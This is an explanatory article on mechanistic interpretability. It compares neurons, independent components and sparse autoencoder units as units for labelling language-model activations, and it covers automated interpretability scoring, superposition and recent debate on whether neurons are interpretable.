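# Neurons, independent components and sparse components as units for interpreting language models

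## Activations, units and labels

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long series of vectors and then a probability for every possible next token. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not choose what these vectors represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

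An activation is the vector at one place in the network for one token. It can hold thousands of numbers, too many to read as a whole, so researchers split it into units and give each unit a label, a short description of what makes it active. Neurons are the obvious units because the network computes them individually. Two other kinds of unit come from analysing many activations together. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose scores are as statistically independent as possible. A sparse autoencoder, a small network, learns to rebuild each activation from a few active units of a large dictionary. The choice of units limits what labelling can find, because a property of the text that no unit tracks gets no label, even if the model represents it clearly.

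### What the model computes for each token

A language model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each input token. Each layer then adds to that vector twice. Its attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and then its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token's vector separately and adds the result. The running sum, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns this sum into a score for each possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out this view.

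The neurons sit inside the MLP block. If $x$ is the residual stream vector that enters the block, then, leaving aside a rescaling step, the block computes

$$h = g(x\,W_{\text{in}}), \qquad m = h\,W_{\text{out}}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ maps $x$ to a wider vector. The function $g$ then acts on each number of that vector separately; the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. What comes out is the hidden layer $h$, and each number in it is one neuron. $W_{\text{out}}$ brings the result back to the width of the residual stream, and this MLP output $m$ is what the block adds to the sum. Neuron by neuron, the second equation is

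$$m = \sum_k h_k\, w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the $k$-th row of $W_{\text{out}}$. Each neuron thus has a pattern that switches it on and a fixed vector that it contributes in proportion to how active it is.

Many recent models use a gated variant, which computes the hidden layer by multiplying two such vectors number by number, after applying the nonlinearity to one of them. For these models, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, a 2024 paper on "safety neurons", and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both treat each value just before the final matrix as a neuron.

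The three sites are easy to confuse. In Pythia-70M, a small open model used in much of this literature, the residual stream has 512 numbers per token, the hidden layer of each MLP block has 2,048 (one per neuron), and the MLP output has 512. Each coordinate of the MLP output is a weighted mixture of all 2,048 neurons. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons with learned units used these output coordinates as the "neuron" baseline instead of actual neurons.

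### One activation, two readings

In a layer with only two dimensions, the activation (3, 4) has coordinates 3 and 4 along the layer's own axes, so two units are active. The axes can be rotated to the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which also have length one and are at right angles. The coordinates are then 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0, so only one unit is active. The vector is the same and no information is lost, but a researcher using the original axes would look for two labels, while one using the rotated axes would look for one.

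In a purely linear network, the coordinates of the intermediate vector are arbitrary, so nothing could settle which reading of it to prefer. Ferrando and colleagues argue this for a network that computes $x W_1 W_2$. If we apply any rotation $O$ to the intermediate vector $x W_1$ and undo it in the next matrix, the output $x W_1 O O^{-1} W_2$ is unchanged.

An elementwise nonlinearity removes this freedom to rotate the axes. ReLU turns the vector (3, −4) into (3, 0). Along the rotated axes, the same vector is (−1.4, −4.8), and ReLU sets both numbers to zero. The two networks compute different things, so the axes along which the nonlinearity acts are a property of the model. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for directions that belong to one. The architecture encourages features (the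 properties of the input that the model represents) to align with these axes but does not force them to, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

The residual stream has no such nonlinearity of its own. As Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, everything that reads from it or adds to it does so through a matrix, and those matrices could absorb any rotation. In theory, then, its coordinates should have no particular meaning, but some have values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Elhage et al. tested whether the coordinates of a single token's activation looked like draws from a Gaussian, as they should if every feature points in a random direction. The tails were far too heavy, and the anomaly disappeared after a random rotation of the same vectors.

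They ruled out layer normalisation (the rescaling step) and rounding error as causes and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm. Adam scales each weight's update separately, so its updates depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Later work supports this explanation. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a version of Adam that does its scaling in a rotated basis, and the outliers almost disappeared. *S2D* (2026) reviews several such results and describes the extreme magnitudes as products of the optimiser that the model does not need to function. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tested interpretability directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and found the residual stream's own coordinates no more interpretable than random directions. The stream therefore has a slightly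 preferred basis as a side effect of training, but that basis does not help in finding meaningful units.

Finding units in the residual stream therefore means looking for directions. A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations, like (0.6, 0.8) above. Its score on a token measures how much of the direction that token's activation contains. For axes at right angles, the score is the sum of products used in the example. A component is a direction together with its scores over many tokens.

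Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest way to choose directions by computation. It first takes the direction along which scores vary most across tokens. Each later direction captures the most remaining variance while staying at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are as many directions as dimensions. Researchers use PCA as a baseline for testing other methods, and Barez and colleagues trace its use on the hidden states of neural networks back to 1991.

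PCA never returns more directions than the space has dimensions. A set with more than that is called overcomplete, and it allows the same activation to be written in more than one way. For example, adding (0.6, 0.8) to the layer's own two axes gives three directions in two dimensions. The activation (3, 4) is then 3 of the first axis plus 4 of the second, 5 of the new direction alone, or any of infinitely many other combinations. The sums of products are 3, 4 and 5, but they no longer work as scores, because adding up those amounts of the three directions gives (6, 8), twice the activation. The scores therefore depend on a further rule, such as "use as few directions as possible", and a different rule can give different scores for the same directions.

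### From a unit to a label

For years researchers labelled neurons by hand, reading the texts that made each one most active. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, automated this work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Their procedure uses a subject model whose neurons are to be labelled, an explainer that writes the labels, and a simulator that tests them (described in Atkinson and Feucht's 2024 course notes, *Automated Interpretability*). The subject model was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator.

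The procedure works with any unit that yields one number per token, not just neurons, so Cunningham and colleagues could apply their version to learned directions, PCA and ICA components, and random directions.

1. Take a fragment of 64 tokens from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and record the unit's activity on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Skip the unit if its activity varies in fewer than 20 fragments.
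2. Pick the 20 fragments with the highest activity. Show five of them to GPT-4, with the number for each token, and ask what the unit responds to. The answer is the label.
3. Give the label, without the numbers, to GPT-3.5. Ask it to predict the unit's activity, token by token, on ten new fragments: five more that activate the unit strongly and five random ones.
4. Compute the correlation between predicted and actual activity over all 640 tokens. This is the automated interpretability score.

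The correlation in the last step is Pearson's. With $a$ for the actual activity on a token, $s$ for the simulated activity, and a bar for the average over all tokens,

$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar a)(s-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar a)^2 \; \sum (s-\bar s)^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the unit's activations, and a score of 0 means that they do not track them. The score depends only on the pattern, so a simulator that always predicts half the true value still scores 1.

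This invented example has two four-token fragments and two candidate labels for a unit. The unit is strongly active in the first fragment, and the second fragment is a random one.

| Token | Actual activity | Predicted from "names of months" | Predicted from "passages about dates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| in | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| March | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| He | 0 | 0 | 0 |
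| may | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| come | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| soon | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first label, actual and predicted activity both average 2. The products of the deviations sum to 80 and the squared deviations to 88 and 96, so the score is 80 / √(88 × 96), or 0.87. The second label only distinguishes the two fragments, without identifying which token matters, but it still scores 0.30.

Real scores are mostly well below 0.87. The labels for the first five units in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries scored from −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object") to 0.57 (a label about the number 5 that also mentions weaker activity on personal names). Neurons scored worse. OpenAI's summary of the work by Bills and colleagues says that the vast majority of the labels for GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8.

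### Which text the score comes from

The mixture of strongly activating and random fragments in step 3 gives a top-and-random score, while random fragments alone give a random-only score. Random text is in principle the fairer test, because it shows how the unit behaves in ordinary use. But most units are inactive most of the time, so a few hundred random tokens will often contain no strong activation of a given unit, and the correlation then depends on weak activity that may be little more than noise. Cunningham and colleagues therefore preferred the mixture and reported random-only scores as a check, which were markedly lower.

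The mixture has its own weakness, as the "passages about dates" label shows. Half the fragments were chosen for their high activity, so a label can receive credit for identifying the kind of text even if it ignores the individual words. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how much credit is available this way. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release, a predictor given each fragment's true average activity, but no information about its tokens, scores 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations from the actual labels score 0.160. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, since labels don't include the true averages, but a cruder rule that predicts 1 throughout the five top fragments and 0 everywhere else still scores 0.227. Chen does not consider this a defect, because naming the right contexts deserves credit. However, a single pooled score doesn't show how much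 of the correlation comes from differences within fragments and how much from differences between them. The correlation splits exactly into these two parts, and Chen recommends reporting the within-fragment part separately. In the table above, all of the 0.87 comes from within fragments and all of the 0.30 from between them.

A unit's score also depends on which examples happen to be sampled. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored units from three kinds of sparse autoencoder while varying the text source, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the label. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the kind of autoencoder for less than 7%. The ten best units on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Averages over many units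 were more stable under most of these changes. This makes it hard to identify a single well-explained unit, but comparisons between whole families of units are less affected, provided that every family is tested on the same texts and models. The study did not include neurons or ICA components, which may differ more from sparse autoencoder units than the kinds of autoencoder differ from one another.

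Two other common scores need less compute than simulation. In detection, a language model is given the label and predicts whether the unit is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, the model is given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens fit the label. Van der Ben and colleagues found that detection was the most stable of the scores they tried and that fuzzing was unreliable under every change they tested.

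### What a good label has to do

A misleading label can still get a high score. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every case in which the unit fires, but also a great many in which it does not. The label "stop after don't" includes no false cases but misses half of those in which the unit fires. The group argues that simulation scoring tends to favour labels that are too broad, like the first. In the invented example, "names of months" likewise scored 0.87 although it predicted a strong response to the verb "may", where the unit was only mildly active.

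Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the labels from OpenAI's release as plain statements about when a neuron is active, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Even among the 0.6% of neurons whose explanations GPT-4 rated best, the neuron was active in only 64% of the cases its label picked out, and the label covered only half of the cases in which the neuron was active.

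They also intervened on the neurons and found no evidence that the model used them to represent the concepts named in the labels. A correlation between a neuron's activity and the input doesn't show how the model uses the neuron. In an example from OpenAI, a neuron that is active on full stops may help the model begin the next word with a capital letter, or it may help keep count of sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI partly addressed this problem with an ablation score. They replaced a neuron's real activity with the simulated activity and measured how far the model's predictions shifted, compared with the shift when they replaced the real activity with its average. The score is 1 for a perfect simulation and 0 for one that does no better than the average. But the test takes a lot of compute, and Atkinson and Feucht report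 that the OpenAI team mostly relied on correlation instead.

The same notes describe an experiment that shows why the stand-in must be used carefully when units are not fixed in advance. Bills and colleagues took random directions in one layer of GPT-2 XL and adjusted them step by step to raise their interpretability scores. The directions reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Directions that are easy to describe therefore exist, and most neurons are not among them. But the procedure selected these directions for being easy to describe and did not check whether the model uses them.

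A score therefore measures one quality of a label, but a comparison of neurons, independent components and sparse components must consider three. A label should be true, meaning that the unit is active in the cases the label describes. It should be specific enough to exclude cases where the unit is inactive. It should also be relevant to how the unit affects the model's later computation.

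## Why neurons were judged the wrong units

Neurons come with the model, so researchers can label them without first training anything or worrying about patterns that a second method has introduced. Early results were encouraging. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found that its neurons seemed understandable, even some that had looked inscrutable at first. They could trace how the network combines wheels and windows to detect a car.

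Three years later the usual view was much more pessimistic. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural unit of computation in a network but not a natural unit for human understanding. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list three observations behind the move away from neurons: single neurons respond to many unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from one layer to the next, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, seem to involve many neurons at once. Independent components and sparse components are mainly attempts to address the first of these.

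### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats three more examples, which Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, another image classifier. One neuron was highly active on lipstick and wild boars, another was highly active on hedge mazes and toy terriers, and a third responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Clock faces and combination locks are both round dials, but the birds have no obvious connection to them.

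Language models have such neurons too. Geva and colleagues (2020) found that the neurons they examined in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) tried to detect concepts in the Pythia models from a handful of neurons at a time. Many individual neurons were polysemantic, but small combinations of them picked out some concepts cleanly. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports that the texts that activate a single neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fall into several well-separated clusters, each with a consistent meaning or structure.

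Cunningham and colleagues looked for the coordinate of Pythia-70M's residual stream that best represents an apostrophe. At the coordinate's highest values, a large share of the tokens are apostrophes. At middle and lower values, it responds to other things, and apostrophes explain very little of its activity. The labelling procedure described above shows the explainer only the most strongly activating fragments, so it would probably return "apostrophes", a label that is accurate only at the top of the range. The coordinate is not strictly a neuron, since no nonlinearity acts on it, so the example illustrates polysemanticity well but is not evidence about the hidden layer of an MLP block.

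Polysemantic units also make computations harder to trace. If the lipstick-and-boars neuron feeds a later neuron, we can't tell from the connection alone which of the two concepts the later neuron uses.

### The argument for leaving neurons

The case for replacing neurons with learned directions has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Many neurons respond to unrelated things.
2. The features that a model represents are directions in the space of activations. The strength of a feature is how far the activation extends along its direction.
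3. A layer represents more features than it has dimensions.
4. Each feature is active on only a small share of tokens.
5. Therefore a method that looks for rarely active directions can recover the features, even though the neurons mix them up.

The superposition hypothesis is the claim that features are directions and that they outnumber the dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues explored it in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Researchers often use "superposition" and "polysemanticity" interchangeably, but polysemanticity is something we observe in neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation of it. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic in a layer with enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

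### Two toy cases

In case A, a toy layer has two neurons and represents two features, "French text" and "baseball". The neurons can take negative values, as neurons in gated models do. The features have directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are at right angles to each other and turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes.

| Case A: what is in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
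| French text, strength 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Baseball, strength 2 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Both, strength 2 each | 2.83 | 0 |

Neuron 1 has the same value for French text and for baseball, so it would look polysemantic to anyone reading it alone. But there are only two features in two dimensions, so each feature can have its own dimension. If we measure the activations along the feature directions instead of the neurons, the first row becomes (2, 0), the second (0, 2) and the third (2, 2). This rotation of the axes removes the polysemanticity, and independent component analysis is a way to find such a rotation from the activations alone.

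Training can produce case A even in a hidden layer, partly because the nonlinearity's pressure on features to line up with neurons can be weak. Features that share neurons interfere only when they are active together, which hardly ever happens if both are rare. Training may then do little to separate them. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues which found that polysemanticity can arise even when a network has enough capacity.

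Another reason is that the computation may call for a mixture. Suppose a network has to multiply two inputs, $x$ and $y$. A layer of neurons can do this with the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4},$$

by approximating each square. Some neurons then respond to $x+y$ and others to $x-y$, so every one of them responds to both inputs. This is case A again, apart from scale. We could also say that $x+y$ and $x-y$ are the real features here and that the neurons only look polysemantic because a researcher expected $x$ and $y$.

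Case B still has two neurons but represents three features, spaced 120 degrees apart. Their directions are $b_1 = (1, 0)$, $b_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $b_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$.

| Case B: active features, strength 2 each | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score along $b_1$ | Score along $b_2$ | Score along $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Feature 2 | −1 | 1.73 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
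| Feature 3 | −1 | −1.73 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rotating the axes doesn't help, because no axis in the plane has a score that depends on only one feature. An axis that responded only to feature 1, for example, would have to be at right angles to both $b_2$ and $b_3$, and no direction in the plane is.

The scores along the three feature directions are still useful when only one feature is active. Replacing the negative scores with zero turns the first three rows of the table into (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which are the correct values. When features 1 and 2 are both active, each scores 1 instead of 2. When all three are active, they cancel out and can't be detected from the activation.

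This is why the argument works only if features are rare. Cunningham and colleagues point out that without high sparsity, interference between the overlapping directions would cancel any benefit from having more of them. If each of the three features is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the tokens with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on 30% of tokens, about a third do. Rarity also justifies the sparse autoencoder's rule of favoring few active units when many combinations give the same activation.

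Superposition causes less interference in high-dimensional spaces than a two-dimensional example suggests. The number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with hundreds or thousands of dimensions could hold many extra features with only slight interference between any two.

A researcher who looks only at neuron 1 sees it respond to unrelated things in both cases. The cat-and-car neuron and Dreyer's examples therefore don't show whether a layer is like case A or case B. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes them all to case A, arguing that any set of coordinates can be exchanged for another without changing the network's behaviour. This argument is insufficient for neurons, because coordinates can be exchanged this way only where the network is linear. The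 paper's explanation also leaves out case B.

### Directions, and how many of them

Some evidence that features are directions comes from adding activations together. If features are directions, the activation for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball should be roughly the sum of the activations for separate pictures of each. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes this test on an image model, ViT-B/16, first with generated pictures of an elephant and a ball, then with real photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together. In both cases, the sum matched the activation for the combined picture. The test covers few images and no text, and additivity on whole pictures doesn't show that each concept inside them has its own direction. Better evidence for language models is that researchers can often identify a property from an activation with a linear classifier, or change a model's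 behaviour by adding a vector to its activations.

Not every feature is just a direction. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, found that merely scaling up the activations of one layer of InceptionV1 changes their meaning for later layers, which should not happen if only their direction mattered. Most researchers in this area seem to accept that some features are not linear and to hope that these account for little of what models do.

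It is also hard to say what counts as a feature. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and add that it need not have a natural description in human terms. For example, a direction might track the entropy of a physical system. Its score would rise when the system gets warmer, and also when two separate gases mix. A researcher who knew no thermodynamics would call it polysemantic. Similarly, some neurons that appear to respond to unrelated things may be responding to things that are related in a way we don't recognise.

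The claim that features outnumber dimensions separates case B from case A. It has the least direct support, because nobody has a list of a model's features to count, but it is easy to believe for the residual stream. Pythia-70M has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a residual stream with 512 dimensions. If we count each token as a feature, there are almost a hundred times as many features as dimensions even before the first layer. Only one of these features is active at a time, which is ideal for superposition.

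Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP hidden layers, where the neurons are. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference, that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gain, and that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. She also points to VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire that splits up a model's weights instead of its activations, which found fewer working parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. This evidence depends on VPD having found all of them. Still, a strong case for superposition in one part of a transformer cannot simply be carried over to another.

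Learned directions can be more interpretable than neurons even when there are no more of them, as in case A. The success of learned dictionaries is therefore not enough to show that they resolve superposition, although Cunningham and colleagues took it as a sign that their method can. Their appendix shows that learned units were more interpretable than the alternatives even in dictionaries with fewer units than the residual stream has dimensions. When they trained dictionaries on MLP layers, so many units never became active that the rest were sometimes fewer than the neurons, but they still found many units that were more interpretable than neurons.

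*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) supports the weaker conclusion that a model can have features that no single neuron detects. InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves at various orientations, with gaps between the orientations they cover. Sparse autoencoders trained on the early layers found additional curve detectors that fill gaps and that a complete list of neuron labels would have left out. They also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that each responded to fewer things.

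It is plausible that features are rare when they represent names, topics or particular words. It is less plausible for properties such as the language of a text or whether a sentence is in the past tense, which may hold for a large share of all tokens. Methods that rely on rarity are less suited to finding such properties. The guarantee that these methods can recover the true features also applies only when the data really is a sum of a few directions at a time.

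### When the shared thing is a word

Ait Hou and Hwa question the argument's starting observation, that a single neuron responds to unrelated concepts. If a neuron is active for "bank" in a sentence about loans and in one about a river, a standard measure would count two unrelated concepts. But the neuron may simply respond to the word. In that case "the word *bank*" is a true and specific label, and the neuron does not combine separate concepts.

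To find out how common this is, they compared pairs of sentences that share a word, a meaning, both or neither.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" for money, twice | "bank" for money and "bank" by a river |
| Different word | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

They used 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have marked the sense of each word, and ran the sentences through nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. For each pair, they measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of neuron values in the hidden layer of the MLP block at the target word. In all nine models, the same word in two senses produced more overlap than two different words with the same meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word in two senses and 0.076 for synonyms. If superposition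 were the main reason for overlap, one might expect a shared word with a different meaning to matter little.

To express the size of the gap, they divide it by the full range of overlap. With $M$ for the average similarity of a group of pairs,

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{word only}} - M_{\text{meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the word and the meaning contribute equally, and a value of 1 means only the word contributes. In GPT-2, the value falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as the model takes in more of the context.

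Ait Hou and Hwa have weak evidence for their claim that the effect is more than a leftover from the token embeddings, which are identical for both senses of a word. The same ratio is 0.713 in GPT-2's raw embeddings and 0.735 in its first layer. The increase is similarly small in most of the other models that read text from left to right, though larger in LLaMA-2-13B. In the two models that read in both directions, the ratio is lower in the first layer than in the embeddings. After the first layer, GPT-2's ratio is well below that of its embeddings. A simpler reading is that the embedding supplies the word's identity, which then gradually becomes less important.

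When the two researchers corrected the scores of GPT-2's neurons for this, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic lost their flag. The true figure may be higher, because the correction considers just the 50 strongest detectors of each word. Among pairs of inputs with ambiguous words that activate a flagged neuron, about 57% share a word form, but the paper acknowledges that these inputs were chosen for being ambiguous. The researchers also report that 67% of GPT-2's word detectors don't distinguish between senses, and conclude that the neurons flagged as polysemantic are mostly word detectors. This doesn't follow, because even if most word detectors ignore meaning, most polysemantic neurons could be something else. A shared word also can't explain why a neuron responds to both lipstick and wild boars in a model that processes only images.

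Neurons whose activity doesn't depend on a word's sense seem to matter little for distinguishing senses. GPT-2 normally identifies the right sense 73% of the time, measured by the probabilities it gives to next words that indicate the sense, such as "loan" or "river". Replacing the activity of sense-selective neurons with its average lowered this accuracy by 8 percentage points, while doing the same to non-selective neurons lowered it by less than one.

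Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Of the units active for an ambiguous word, 18% to 36% did not distinguish its senses, depending on the model and layer, and a dictionary four times as large did no better. One unit in a GPT-2 dictionary responded alike to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Its automatic label was "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". Ait Hou and Hwa describe the unit as encoding word form, but a unit active for so many words can hardly identify any one of them. It may be better evidence that some learned units are neither rarely active nor easy to describe.

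A shared word can also be one that the neuron promotes in the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a question about password cracking and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. The neuron's existing automatic label describes when it activates and does not mention John. When Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute instead of what activates them, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This does not rule out a neuron adding one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another.

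### Cammarata's proposal

The most sweeping challenge comes from Nick Cammarata, who helped make the original case. He worked on *Zoom In*, started OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically, and is now at Goodfire. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence for superposition in neurons.

His alternative is a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one function and adds related ones, each of which can lead to more. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy". Later it also responded to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", in which those two letters are never adjacent. Each step was small, but someone who sees only the finished neuron finds two triggers with no visible connection. Under superposition, a network can combine any features that rarely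 interfere, so we learn almost nothing from which ones it combines. If the features were instead grouped by recursive generalization, there is a reason for each one, and a researcher can hope to find it.

Cammarata has the most evidence on InceptionV1. *Zoom In* showed a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and interpreted this as the network storing "car" in a combination that later neurons could read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the right shape. He also retrained the network with architectural improvements that became common later, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons were interpretable in the original, but he finds 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The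 smaller networks used coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together as superposition would predict.

For language models, he relies on audits that he calls preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, he treats each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate poles, and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, his OpenAI project found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the standard all changed. A neuron can have one main job and still have a label that predicts its activity badly. He says the 90% estimate depends on how many weak activations he counts and what he is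 willing to call one thing, and that it should serve only as a rough guide.

This flexibility is the proposal's main weakness, because people are good at finding connections after the fact. The news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports Cammarata's new explanation of the cat-and-car neuron, that it responds to a V shape found in both. That may well be right, and one could test it by showing the network V shapes that are neither cats nor cars. But people could find a similar explanation for many pairs of things, including some that a network put together at random. Watching neurons during training is a better test, because recursive generalization predicts that "diy" must come before "do it yourself". Cammarata says the pattern holds wherever he has looked, but a count of how often it fails in neurons chosen in advance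 would be more convincing.

Other researchers quickly objected. According to the same news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it leaves the underlying problems as hard as they were. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Hilton's estimate could be right even if every neuron had one clear meaning, because a researcher could label each neuron well and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them work together.

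Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which argues that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a generally admiring reply, notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether this holds for models whose architecture is secret.

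The claim about sparsity has already met a more specific challenge. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the selected parts of one model on each token and set the others to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for the same rise in loss. Within a family, larger models need a smaller share, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model down to 21.5% in the largest. But they have so many more neurons that the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear label, a list of 286,000 of them is of little use to a human reader as an explanation of a single token.

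This doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one main function, because how many neurons are active is a separate question from what each one means. inneratom-ai plan to test the 90% figure next with their own labelling study.

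## Independent components

Turning the axes by 45 degrees separated the two features in case A, but we knew their directions in advance. ICA has to find such directions from the activations alone.

Engineers developed ICA to separate mixed signals. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, start from two people speaking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the weights depend on its distance from each speaker. The task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone, without knowing the weights. As an equation,

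$$x = As.$$

In the microphone example, $x$ holds the two recorded values at one moment and $s$ holds the values of the two voices. For a language model, $x$ is the activation on one token, $s$ holds the strength of each feature on that token, and each column of the matrix $A$ is the direction of one feature. The activation is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

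Since $A$ and $s$ are both unknown, infinitely many pairs fit the data. ICA narrows them down by assuming that the entries of $s$, called the sources, are statistically independent. Basic ICA also assumes that $A$ is square and invertible, so there are as many sources as dimensions. Once we have $A$, we can compute $s = Wx$, where $W$ is the inverse of $A$.

Each component therefore has two vectors, a column of $A$ and a row of $W$. Raising the component's score by one adds the column to the activation, and multiplying the activation by the row gives the score. In case A the two vectors are the same, because the feature directions are at right angles. If the directions are instead (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the row for the first component is (1, −0.75). Multiplying the activation (1, 0) by this row gives 1, and multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by it gives 0, so the second feature no longer affects the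 first component's score.

### What independence adds

Two scores are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Formally, their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities, $p(s_1, s_2) = p(s_1)\,p(s_2)$. Being uncorrelated is a weaker condition, which requires only that the average of their product equals the product of their averages. This rules out a straight-line trend between the scores but not other relationships.

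Hyvärinen and Oja give an example with four equally likely points: (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. The product of their squares averages 0, but it would average 1/4 if the coordinates were independent.

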